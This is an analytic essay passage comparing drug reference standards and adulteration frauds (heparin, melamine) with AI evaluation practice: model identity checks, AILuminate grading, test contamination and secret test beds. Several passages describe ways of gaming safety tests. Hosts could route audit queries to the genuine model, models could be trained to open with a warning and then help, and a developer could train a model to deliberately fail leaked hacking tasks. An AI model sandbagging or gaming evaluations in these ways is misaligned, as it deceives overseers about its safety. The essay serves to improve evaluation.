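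Pharmacists distinguish the active ingredient from the finished tablet, because a tablet can contain the right drug and still fail to release it. A model's weights are like the ingredient, and the deployed service is like the tablet. Which of them has to stay the same depends on the claim being tested. If an institute wants to know whether a model can design a cyberattack, the weights matter most, because someone may run them without the company's filters. If it wants to know whether the public can get dangerous instructions from a chatbot, the filters and system prompt are part of what it is testing.

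Testers have three main kinds of evidence about identity:

| Evidence | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights file | Two files are identical to the last bit | Software, prompts and filters, and whether a host loaded that file |
| Dated version name | The company says this is the same version | What the company counts as a change, and whether it kept its word |
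| Statistical test of outputs | On the chosen prompts and at that time, the outputs resembled the reference's | Other prompts, later requests and the cause of any difference |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the string. The hash is by far the strongest evidence of the three, but it can be too strict, because a quantised copy has a different hash even if its answers are nearly the same. For a closed model, only the company can calculate the hash, and outsiders cannot confirm that the hashed file produces the answers they receive.

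Whether a version name reliably identifies what users receive depends on the company's practice. Claude Sonnet 4 kept its name throughout the 2025 faults, and anyone who asked Together AI for version 0.3 of Mistral-7B in February got something else.

Statistical tests are the only option that does not require trusting the host. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the error rates of two such tests on six endpoints they had built, three that served the advertised model and three that secretly served a different one. A fingerprinting method, which matches a model's answers to those of known models, wrongly flagged the unaltered endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. A test of whether two sets of answers came from the same distribution missed almost 19% of the substitutions.

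Zhang and colleagues then fingerprinted 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed. If the test wrongly fails 3% of genuine endpoints, fewer than one of the 24 should fail by chance, although that rate comes from only three genuine endpoints. Researchers have used resellers of this kind in at least 187 papers.

The fingerprints were less reliable for identifying which models the resellers had served instead. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored within eight points of the real GPT-5 on competition maths. A model that small is very unlikely to score so high, which suggests that the method picked the nearest match in its database rather than the right model.

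Passing the fingerprint test did not guarantee the same behaviour either. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Harmfulness scores also differed, ranging from somewhat below the official model's to nearly double.

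A dishonest host could also defeat these tests on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers hosts that recognise benchmark questions or randomly mix the answers of two models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a host could spot specially constructed queries and send only those to the genuine model. An auditor therefore has reason to make test queries look like ordinary traffic, unlike the query "x".

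None of this helps once a company retires a model. In 2023, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, according to the critique of the ChatGPT study. Once a snapshot is gone, outsiders can no longer repeat a disputed test, look for a fault in the original set-up or try the model on new questions. A medicines laboratory can keep a sealed sample of a batch after the factory has shut down, but only the company has a copy of a closed model. Together AI's redirection did not rule out further tests, because anyone with a copy of the Mistral weights can still run them.

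### A frozen model in place of a vial

Open-weight models are therefore the obvious candidates for reference standards, and in some ways they are better than physical ones. Institutes can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file. The copies do not degrade and the stock cannot run out, so institutes need not calibrate a new lot against the old one every few years. If the reference model's score changes, a matching hash rules out a change in the model itself, a check that the keepers of the prototype kilogram did not have for its mass.

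The software and hardware around the weights do change. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) fingerprinted an endpoint at regular intervals, using 800 short requests each time. When they switched a model to a different serving program, the next fingerprint showed the change. In November 2025 they monitored one version of the open model Kimi K2 at several hosts. They detected no change at Moonshot, the model's developer, but at DeepInfra nearly every fingerprint differed significantly from the one before.

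An institute could avoid much of this by running the reference model on its own machines and archiving the serving software with the weights. The machines will eventually need replacing, and old software may not run on new chips. The institute would then need to run the model on the old and new machines side by side for a period, just as pharmacopoeias overlap successive lots of a reference standard.

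A harder problem is that the reference stays the same while models improve. Suppose a badly worded prompt cuts the odds of success by a third. A reference model that normally scores 50% drops to 40%, which is easy to see, but one that normally scores 3% drops to 2%, which looks like noise. The reference model may also lack the feature that a fault affects. If a host ignores the setting for how long a model should reason, an old model that does not reason at length will get its usual score, while new models that do will be underestimated.

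This is the AI version of poor commutability, and it gets worse as the reference model ages. Institutes would probably need a range of frozen models from different makers and would have to keep adding recent ones.

### AILuminate and its moving reference

AILuminate, a safety benchmark, already grades AI systems against reference models. MLCommons, a non-profit association for AI benchmarks, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. According to MLCommons, the benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard and has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. A set of AI judges decides whether each response violates the standard.

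Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain the grading. The main quantity is

relative score = system's share of violating responses / reference's share of violating responses.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the standard |
| Very Good | Relative score of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 |
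| Poor | 3 or more |

The reference comes from the two best-scoring models that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. For each hazard, and for the overall grade, the benchmark uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. This guarantees that at least two widely available models earn a grade of Good or better, so developers know the grade is achievable.

It also means that a grade of Good can cover a high rate of failure. On the French result sheet that MLCommons published for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the range for Good is 15.1% to 45.2% violating responses on prompts about weapons of mass destruction, and 4.9% to 14.7% on prompts about hate. The true rates are probably lower, because the judges tend to mark safe responses as unsafe. MLCommons describes Good as competitive with the present state of the art and warns that a good result does not show that a model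 is safe. A buyer who sees only the grade could easily think it does.

The reference will also change. Ghosh and colleagues expect it to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone. If a system has 6% violating responses and the reference has 5%, the relative score is 1.2, which is Good. If the next reference has 2.5%, the same system gets 2.4, which is Fair, although it is no less safe. This may be a sensible way to encourage progress, but it makes grades from different years hard to compare unless each report also gives the percentages and the reference used.

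Ghosh and colleagues argue that dividing by the reference's score largely offsets the judges' errors, since the same judges graded both. Division cancelled the sensitivity of the two laboratories' detectors in the tablet assay, but it does not cancel false alarms. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 3% of safe responses and miss no violations. A system with a true violation rate of 1% will show about 4.0%, and a reference with a true rate of 4% will show about 6.9%. The relative score rises from 0.25 to 0.58, and the grade falls from Very Good to Good. False alarms thus make systems look more alike than they are. They would also prevent any system from earning Excellent, since even a flawless one would appear to violate the standard 3% of the time.

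### Linking an old test set to a new one

Test sets need replacing too, for example when their questions leak or most models get nearly everything right. To keep a continuous record, an institute can run the old and new sets on the same reference models and work out how to convert one score into the other.

Here is an invented example. An institute has an old set of 500 harmful requests and a new, more difficult set of 500. Three frozen models refuse these shares:

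| Reference model | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 16% |
| B | 50% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 50% |

The percentages fall by different amounts, but the odds of refusal fall by almost the same factor. Model B's odds go from 50/50, or 1, to 30/70, or 0.43. For A and C the factor is 0.44 and 0.43. The link is therefore

odds on the old set = odds on the new set / 0.43.

A new system refuses 80% of the new set, which is odds of 4 to 1. Its estimated odds on the old set are 4 / 0.43 = 9.3, or a refusal rate of 90%. The 95% range, allowing for chance in the choice of requests, is about 88% to 92%.

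That range assumes the link holds for the new system, and there are two reasons to doubt it. The reference models scored between 16% and 50% on the new set, so the institute has extended the link well beyond the scores it checked. The new set may also test something slightly different from the old one. Suppose it contains more requests disguised as fiction, and a fourth model, D, was specially trained against that disguise. D refuses 50% of the old set and 60% of the new one. From D's new score, the link would estimate 78% for the old set, which is 28 points too high. Running more requests would narrow the range around that estimate without correcting the error.

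The same thing happens with real benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale using 1,324 scores. Their equation is

log-odds of the score = slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty),

where the slope depends on the benchmark. With equal slopes, it reduces to the constant factor in the invented example. The scale has no natural zero, so they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, an arbitrary choice like the size of an International Unit.

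The scale predicted most scores fairly well, but several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A link between those two benchmarks based only on Claude models would therefore be misleading if applied to Gemini. Ho and colleagues also found the difficulty of the newest benchmarks hard to estimate, because few models had yet scored well on them.

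Three reference models are too few to reveal such exceptions reliably. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a price index for AI services, links older and newer models through benchmarks that have been run on both. It uses a benchmark only if there are scores for at least ten models from before July 2024 and at least ten from after, and if the later models' scores have a standard deviation of at least 10 points. An institute replacing a safety test could adopt a similar rule and leave one or two reference models out of the calculation to check whether the link predicts their scores. If it does not, the institute should start a new series instead of converting the old one. Retired closed models cannot be run on the new test, so their scores on it can only be estimated.

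## Cases in which contaminated or adulterated products passed official tests

Worn cylinders and misrouted servers distort test results by accident, but a supplier who gets paid when a bad batch passes has a reason to distort them deliberately. This happened with tests of heparin, a blood thinner, and of protein in food.

### How the adulterated heparin passed

Doctors have used heparin since 1935, especially in surgery and kidney dialysis. Most manufacturers extract it from the lining of pigs' intestines. It is a mixture of long sugar chains that vary in length and in the position of their sulfate groups, so chemists could not define it as precisely as acetaminophen. Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues explain in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (2019) that the early monographs relied mainly on what heparin does. In USP's potency test, a laboratory compared the sample's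 effect on the clotting of sheep plasma with that of a reference standard.

The test relied on the assumption that the sample was heparin and that any adulterant would weaken it. Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) does not fit that assumption because it also thins blood. Chemists make it by attaching extra sulfate groups to chondroitin sulfate, a related sugar chain, and it costs less than heparin.

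Heparin works mainly through antithrombin, a blood protein that blocks two clotting enzymes, thrombin and factor Xa. According to USP staff in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Inside USP* (2009), the adulterant OSCS blocks thrombin through a different protein, heparin cofactor II. The sheep plasma used in the test also contains that protein, so the test measured the adulterant's effect as heparin activity.

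A product diluted with inert filler can pass a potency test if the minimum is low enough. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* (Vilanova, Vairo et al., 2019) reports that pig heparin has about 200 units per milligram. The Brazilian Pharmacopoeia required only 140 until 2009, so a batch with 30% inert powder would have had 200 × 0.7 = 140 units per milligram and passed.

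### The harm and the search for its cause

In January 2008, the FDA and the manufacturer Baxter began receiving hundreds of reports of bad reactions to heparin, including allergic reactions and sudden drops in blood pressure. Baxter recalled its heparin in February. Germany soon reported similar cases.

Wechsler (2008) reported in *FDA Inspection Program Under Scrutiny* that Baxter's usual tests on incoming ingredients did not detect the oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) in its heparin. NMR and capillary electrophoresis could detect it. In an NMR spectrum, OSCS produces a signal at about 2.15 parts per million, close to but distinct from one of heparin's own signals. Capillary electrophoresis uses an electric field to pull molecules through a very thin tube. OSCS has more sulfate groups than heparin, and therefore more charge, so the two separate in the tube.

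The number of deaths is uncertain:

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Wechsler, April 2008 | As many as 20 |
| Medical Xpress (2008), June | More than 200 |
| Vilanova and colleagues, 2019 | 81, with 785 reports of serious reactions |
| Devlin and colleagues, 2019 | More than 100 in North America |

Another paper, *1D and 2D-HSQC NMR*, reports at least 81 deaths linked to the adulterant. Some of the difference between the counts may come from deciding which deaths to include, since many patients who receive heparin are already seriously ill and a death after an injection may have had another cause.

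### Three revisions of the monograph

USP revised its heparin sodium monograph in stages:

| Official from | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2008 | Identity tests by NMR and capillary electrophoresis |
| 1 October 2009 | New potency test, chromatography in place of electrophoresis, more impurity tests |
| 2014 | Limits on the length of the chains, tighter impurity limits |

The first was an emergency revision, for which USP's laboratories checked methods that the FDA had developed and USP held two online meetings to get comments. The new text became official the day USP posted it, instead of the usual six months later. To move this quickly, USP left some problems for later. Its *Heparin Monograph Revision* (2008) called the two new tests an interim solution and kept the sheep plasma test for potency. For more than 15 months, OSCS could still register as heparin in that test, so detecting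 it depended on the identity tests.

The second revision replaced the sheep plasma with purified reagents, so heparin had to block thrombin through antithrombin, without help from other plasma proteins. The monograph also required the sample's effects on factor Xa and thrombin to be nearly equal, with a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1.

USP released five new reference standards with this revision, including one for OSCS. A later version of the monograph, USP's *Heparin Sodium*, requires the laboratory to check its NMR instrument with a system suitability solution of heparin containing 1% OSCS.

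The heparin monograph now relies on orthogonal methods, which rest on different principles and so tend to miss different problems. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) describes four. NMR examines the building blocks of the chains and how they join, chromatography separates the chains largely by charge, a third method measures their size, and the potency test measures their effect on clotting enzymes. If two tests each missed 10% of bad batches and their misses were independent, only 1% would pass both. This multiplication works for accidental contamination but not for a substance designed to pass both tests, although designing one is harder and probably more expensive than designing a substance to pass a single test.

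Other pharmacopoeias followed USP's first revision with their own. According to the October instalment of Pharmaceutical Technology's *Inside USP* (2009), the European Pharmacopoeia was planning its next revision by July 2009. It intended to refine its NMR test, adopt a thrombin-based potency test, and raise the minimum potency to 180 units per milligram. Manufacturers at a workshop that month supported modernisation but worried that the pharmacopoeias' requirements would diverge. By 2014 the US, European and Japanese texts used largely the same procedures, though their limits could still differ slightly.

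Szajek and colleagues credit the new tests with ending the spike in reported reactions. The recall had also removed contaminated heparin from the US market, so the timing alone does not establish how much the tests contributed. Devlin and colleagues warn that methods chosen to detect OSCS may offer little protection against other adulterants. Szajek and colleagues, several of whom worked for USP or the FDA, do not think another contaminant would get past the new monograph. The tests of structure and chain length support this view because they check whether a sample has the properties of heparin, not only whether it contains OSCS, although nobody can try every substance that a future adulterator might make.

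### Nitrogen in place of protein

Food laboratories commonly estimate protein by measuring nitrogen, using the Kjeldahl method or another test, and often multiply the result by 6.25. Melamine, a cheap chemical used in laminates and glues, is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so one gram of it registers as about 4.2 grams of protein (0.667 × 6.25).

If a litre of milk contains 32 grams of protein, adding a tenth of a litre of water reduces the concentration to about 29 grams per litre. Adding roughly 0.7 grams of melamine per litre brings the measured protein back to 32 grams per litre.

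*The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt et al., 2009) describes how people at milk-collecting stations in China added melamine to milk on a large scale so that it would pass protein tests. Melamine can form stones in the kidneys and bladder. By 1 December 2008, the Chinese authorities had confirmed 294,000 cases of illness and six deaths among infants and young children who had consumed the milk. Parents had complained to the manufacturer Sanlu as early as December 2007. The company found melamine in its products in June 2008 but did not tell the local government until August.

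*Preventing the Adulteration of Food Protein*, an article by USP staff for the Institute of Food Technologists, cites a 1959 report of the same trick, in which sellers added urea, another nitrogen-rich chemical, to animal feed. Urea turned up in wheat in 1988, perhaps after testers had stopped regarding it as a threat. In 2007, melamine in wheat gluten poisoned cats and dogs in North America. *Evaluation of a novel syndromic surveillance system* reports that companies recalled more than 54 million cans and pouches of pet food. It cites a survey with 424 confirmed cases, but according to the paper, the full extent is unknown. The food industry still did not apply the lesson to milk until babies developed kidney failure.

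IFT recommends testing for what should be in a food instead of only for known adulterants. It concedes that a purity test can miss small amounts, but argues that adulterators usually have to add a lot to make a profit, such as 10% melamine to halve the cost of wheat gluten. Milk is an exception. Sanlu milk powder collected from children's homes contained a median of 1,900 milligrams of melamine per kilogram, or 0.19%. The profit came from adding water, which is a normal component of milk, and the melamine only hid the dilution.

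A better test removes the protein from the sample before measuring nitrogen, so melamine no longer counts as protein. The dairy industry had developed a version of this test by 2006, but it helps only if buyers use it. After the scandal, USP proposed a test for non-protein nitrogen in skimmed milk powder. It also sells milk powder with four known concentrations of melamine, so laboratories can check that their methods detect it.

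### A stand-in that someone could buy cheaply

Routine tests estimated heparin from how much a sample delayed clotting, and protein from how much nitrogen it contained. Both methods were reasonable for unadulterated batches, in which more heparin or protein gave a higher reading. In each case, someone then found a cheap substance that raised the reading without adding heparin or protein, and the routine tests did not check for unexpected substances.

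The European Pharmacopoeia's *General Notices* (2010) state that the requirements do not cover all possible impurities, and that an impurity is not acceptable merely because the prescribed tests miss it. In a proposal to revise its *General Notices and Requirements*, USP likewise says that a test for every possible contaminant is not always practical. Barth (2023) explains in *Module 3*, an EDQM training course, that a manufacturer in Europe must develop a suitable test if its product contains a new impurity that the monograph does not control. This safeguard depends on the manufacturer knowing about the impurity and acting honestly.

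A refusal rate could fail in the same way as the clotting test. In the institutes' multilingual exercise, the judge model often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by training it to add warnings. A second judge model might make the same mistake, so it would not be an orthogonal check. Asking a specialist whether the reply would help someone commit a crime would be closer to one.

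### Inspecting the factory

Tests on a finished sample cannot show where its ingredients came from, so regulators also inspect factories. European Pharmacopoeia standards are considered valid only for products made within a suitable quality system. In the heparin case, both testing and inspection failed. The FDA should have inspected the plant in Changzhou, China, that supplied Baxter's ingredient in 2004. Wechsler reports that officials checked the record of another firm with a similar name and decided that no visit was necessary. China's drug regulator had not inspected the plant either, because it classed the plant as a chemical manufacturer.

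When FDA inspectors finally visited the plant in February 2008, they found inadequate testing and crude heparin from an unacceptable vendor. They could not link these faults to the patients' reactions. An earlier visit might not have prevented the harm, because the supply chain reached back through middlemen to small village workshops that processed pig intestines.

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2008), a report by the US Congress's audit office, estimated that the FDA inspected about 8% of foreign drug plants a year. At that rate, the FDA would need more than 13 years to inspect each one once, compared with 2.7 years for domestic plants. The FDA began opening overseas offices in November 2008 and now reviews test data for every batch of heparin before accepting a shipment.

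Inspection also has gaps. Foreign plants have generally known in advance when inspectors were coming. According to GAO, the FDA made three foreign inspections between March and 1 October 2020, during the pandemic, compared with more than 600 over the same months in each of the two previous years. Laboratories can still test shipped samples when inspectors cannot travel, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of check. For an AI model, the equivalent of a factory inspection would be an examination of how the company trained it. Training records might reveal that the company had rewarded the opening warnings, which a score would not.

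### Whether public methods helped the cheats

Publishing a test may help people cheat it, though there is no direct evidence that the people who adulterated the heparin consulted the monograph. Anyone could learn that buyers judged heparin by clotting and milk by nitrogen, and both adulterants were well suited to passing those tests. IFT describes the melamine fraud as exploiting a weakness in widely used methods, and Devlin and colleagues call the clotting test easy to circumvent. Szajek and colleagues say that the heparin adulteration was apparently deliberate and that the full details may never be known.

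The tests would have been hard to keep secret anyway, because thousands of laboratories have to run them and a supplier can learn a lot from which batches a buyer accepts. Publishing a test also helps a cheat more when the test is weak than when it is specific. A cheat who knows that the laboratory will use NMR still has to make something with heparin's structure, which may cost more than supplying real heparin.

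Openness also helped laboratories respond. Once USP had published the new methods, manufacturers could run them on their own stock and submit improvements, several of which shaped the second revision. After the milk scandal, an international food safety network circulated methods for detecting melamine and a list of laboratories that could use them. These cases strongly support publishing a method quickly once someone has found a fault. They are weaker evidence that public tests expose faults in the first place, since the official heparin tests had not detected the contamination and investigators needed other techniques. Publishing an AI test also creates the risk that a developer could train a model on its questions.

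### Failures that nobody noticed

Investigators found the adulterated heparin because patients soon became ill and their hospitals reported it. Other failures are much harder to notice. Vilanova and colleagues found that heparin in use at their own hospital in Brazil contained about 5% OSCS by mass, although none of the patients given it there had shown the typical reactions. In their laboratory, that batch of OSCS did not trigger the process that lowers blood pressure. The hospital would probably never have known about the contamination without an NMR instrument nearby. Among 2,085 children screened after the milk scandal, 348 had stones, but only a quarter had symptoms.

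People can misidentify the cause of harm even when the harm is visible. In 2008, Brazilian hospitals began reporting dangerous bleeding around heart operations, and doctors at first blamed the adulterated heparin. Vilanova and colleagues attribute the bleeding to genuine heparin from cattle, sold under the same name as pig heparin. Patients need about twice as much cattle heparin for the same effect, and therefore more of the antidote that surgeons give afterwards. The hospitals were using doses meant for pig heparin.

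Case reports cannot show how often official tests fail, because that would require counting all the bad batches that passed, including those that harmed nobody or whose victims nobody counted. For example, heparin diluted with an inert powder before 2008 might have passed the potency test without causing the cluster of reactions that led investigators to oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS).

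## Test-set contamination and the choice between public and secret tests

Getting adulterated heparin past its official test required finding another substance that thinned blood. An AI developer can beat a published test by accident, because it trains its models on web text that may include the test.

### How questions get into a model

Test questions often get into training data through simple copying. Researchers post a test on a code-sharing site, other people repost the questions with answers, and the next company to collect web text picks them up.

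Deleting exact copies of test questions from training data leaves paraphrases and translations in place. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. The model scored about 86% on MMLU, roughly level with the far larger GPT-4. Companies also train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. If that other model was trained on the test, its output may closely resemble the questions even though nobody copied them.

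A test can influence which version of a model a company releases even if none of the test's questions enter the training data. Suppose a company has 20 equally able versions of a model, but their scores on a particular test differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points because some happen to suit it better. If the company releases the version with the highest score, that score will on average be about 2.8 points too high, and the version will do no better than the others on new questions. Companies do choose between versions in this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tried 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4.

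Agents with web access can look up the answers to public tests. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studied search agents on three question sets. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. This changes the overall score by only about half a point, but the share of affected questions could grow as more copies appear, and agents could still find copies on other sites with Hugging Face blocked.

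The direction of the error depends on the type of test. Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests it has never met, but its training data contained a fifth of the test's requests along with model refusals, so it refuses all of those. Its score is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%,

and it looks safer than it is. Contamination of a hacking test would instead make the model look more dangerous, which is a less harmful mistake. But a developer that wanted to avoid restrictions could also use leaked hacking tasks to train the model to fail them.

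### Looking for leaks

An overlap search compares the test with the training data and flags shared sequences of words, such as the 13-word sequences that OpenAI used for GPT-3. It finds copies reliably but can miss a reworded question, which may share no long sequence with the original. Only the company that trained a closed model can search its training data, so outsiders have to trust the result it reports.

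Some test developers put a marker in their files, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Companies can filter out any document that contains the code, and if a finished model can complete it, the model has probably trained on such a document. OpenAI left the BIG-bench test out of its GPT-4 results in 2023 after finding that parts of it had got into the training data. Searching for the code misses questions copied without it, and someone who pastes three questions into a forum will probably leave it out.

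A twin test, newly written to resemble an existing one, can help detect contamination without access to the training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school maths problems in the style of GSM8K, which the safety institutes later used in their pilot. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Twin tests can reveal only fairly large effects, because with 1,200 problems in each set and a score near 80%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 3.2 points. The writers also have to match the old set's difficulty, since a harder new set can look like contamination and an easier one can hide it.

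Researchers can also check for memorisation by comparing a model's responses to questions published before and after its release. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of maths problems. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of those questions, but for none of the problems published after its release. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different company, did so for 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions. This is about as clear as evidence of memorised questions gets, though it doesn't show how much memorisation raised the model's score.

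*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) used a related test on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that Bjarnason and colleagues ran repeatedly. Models saw only the description of a fault, without the code, and had to name the file that needed fixing. The best result was 76% on the benchmark's tasks and 53% on tasks from other projects. Some of the 23-point gap may reflect general knowledge rather than contamination, because the benchmark draws on popular projects that any programmer would know well. Date comparisons are also imperfect, because later questions may be harder and some "new" competition problems have older versions online.

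### The benchmark that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and paid professional developers to screen its tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised others to do the same, after finding that leading models from several companies could reproduce the original human-written fix, or details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

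OpenAI's other reason was faulty tests. It audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve, and judged that about 59% had tests that could reject a correct solution. A model that remembered the original fix could pass such a task, while one that wrote a different but valid fix would fail. Higher scores at the top of the scale might therefore have reflected better recall of the original fixes rather than more skill.

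OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI developed. It has a public set of tasks and others that Scale keeps private.

### Why a monograph can be public and an AI test may not be

Publishing the assay for acetaminophen does not change the molecule, so it does very little harm. The benefits are large, because any buyer can repeat the test, and a manufacturer that fails can see why and dispute the result.

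A published AI test can end up in the training data of later models, and it then becomes less informative with each new model. The most widely used tests deteriorate fastest because they have the most copies.

However, publication harms some parts of a monograph more than others. Institutes could publish what a test measures, how they run it, how they score it and what result is acceptable, and keep only the questions private. Developers could still train a model for that type of task. This is acceptable if the model gains a real ability to refuse harmful requests. But if it learns to pass by opening with a warning and then helping, the scoring rule was bad, and keeping the rule secret would only have delayed that discovery.

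### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public method, private questions | Copies of the questions on the web | A closed model's company receives the questions during the test |
| Rotating questions | Long exposure of any one question | The supply runs out, and new sets may differ in difficulty |
| Generated questions | Memorised answers | Models learn the template |
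| A trusted holder | Leaks by the many institutes that use the test | Outsiders cannot find faulty questions |

Private prompts work best alongside public ones from the same pool, because comparing the two scores can help detect contamination. AILuminate has 12,000 public and 12,000 private prompts in each language. If a system gives violating responses to about 10% of both sets, and the prompts are independent, chance should rarely produce a difference of more than 0.8 percentage points. A larger difference would suggest that the developer had trained on the public prompts.

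An institute that rotates its test questions, retiring 500 of its 3,000 after each round, will run out after six rounds. That may take less than a year if companies release models every few weeks or months. The institute also has to link each new set of questions to the old one, which introduces errors.

Generating new questions takes little work when a program can check the answers. In a hacking test, the practice machine can get a new secret string each time, so memorising the old string is useless. But a memorised way of breaking in will still work unless the program also changes the weakness. People still have to check generated versions of harmful requests, because a small change of wording can make a request innocent, as happened when the Malay translation of one prompt turned "forge" into "copy".

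A trusted holder keeps the questions, runs the tests and publishes the scores. This is the remedy that governments and companies have recently tried.

### NIST's sealed test bed

In July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST (2026), data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can get, and model providers submit models. NIST runs all the models on the same data with the same scoring and publishes each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty. The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* say that NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

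AITE therefore keeps its questions secret and publishes the results, much as a measurement institute might. It launched with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks in four phases. The first tests concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, so AITE is evidence that a government laboratory can organise secret tests, but not yet evidence about measuring safety. NIST also warns against expecting results on these tasks to carry over to new ones.

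AITE depends on voluntary participation, a weakness that would matter more for a safety test. In its older evaluations of technologies such as biometrics, NIST also tests only what owners submit. An official medicines laboratory can buy a packet in a shop and test it, but a developer with a doubtful model could stay out of a voluntary test.

The other weakness is that private questions don't prevent selection. A company that submitted 20 versions and kept the best would gain the same 2.8 points as before without seeing a question. Limiting the number of submissions would help, as would a final set of questions that the holder uses only once.

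Closed models also pose a problem for secret tests, because either the holder must send the questions to the company's servers or the company must hand over the model, its most valuable property. NIST is working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on software meant to satisfy the security needs of both developers and data owners. Without such software, the questions stay private after the first test only if the company keeps a promise not to store or train on them.

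### Chemistry questions and the case for secrecy

Besides preventing contamination, keeping a test private can keep dangerous information from spreading. A good test of whether a model can help make a chemical weapon consists of questions whose answers would help someone make one, and a collection of these questions with expert answers would be a manual. Even the questions alone may reveal which steps are difficult.

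WMDP is a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, used as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used its 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions and found accuracies from 58.6% to 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The report fixed the exact version of the questions, so every model answered the same ones, but the models may have seen them before. Contamination is especially troublesome for a proxy, because a model that has memorised the answers to harmless questions may know nothing about the dangerous ones they represent.

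*ChemGuard-MS* (2026), which describes a system for blocking chemical misuse, plans to publish its findings but control access to any data that contains usable chemistry or reusable ways around the safeguards.

Scale and NIST's AI centre (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) developed DualChem, which was released in October 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions about laboratory chemistry that could be used for legitimate research or for harm. The more than 30 models tested answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help. Models often answered questions despite identifying them as potentially dangerous.

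Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, explained the secrecy in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). He said that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so governments need their own, and that Scale holds the data out so that models have never seen it. This argument is sound for a new test but will weaken as the test is used, because Scale has already run the questions on more than 30 models, and some of those models' developers may have received them.

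Because the DualChem questions are secret, outsiders cannot check them. When a leading model gets a third of them wrong, it may be because chemistry is hard or because some of the reference answers are mistaken. PhD-level experts reviewed the questions, but professional developers had also screened SWE-bench Verified, and the later audit still found many faults. Outsiders could find the defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0 only because they could read its tasks.

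Scale also has conflicts of interest as a test holder. It builds tests for private companies as well as governments, and Meta, whose models such a test might cover, bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. USP has conflicts of interest too, but a laboratory that distrusts USP can run the assay itself.

### A framework that the government will not show

The US government's own testing programme is even more secret. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and, separately, a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. Under the framework, developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access before release, and selected "trusted partners" would also get early access. The tests concern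 hacking, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

An official announced on 3 August that the White House's framework for evaluating AI models was finished and acknowledged that it was unclassified, but would not describe it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through it the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that the order did not require publication.

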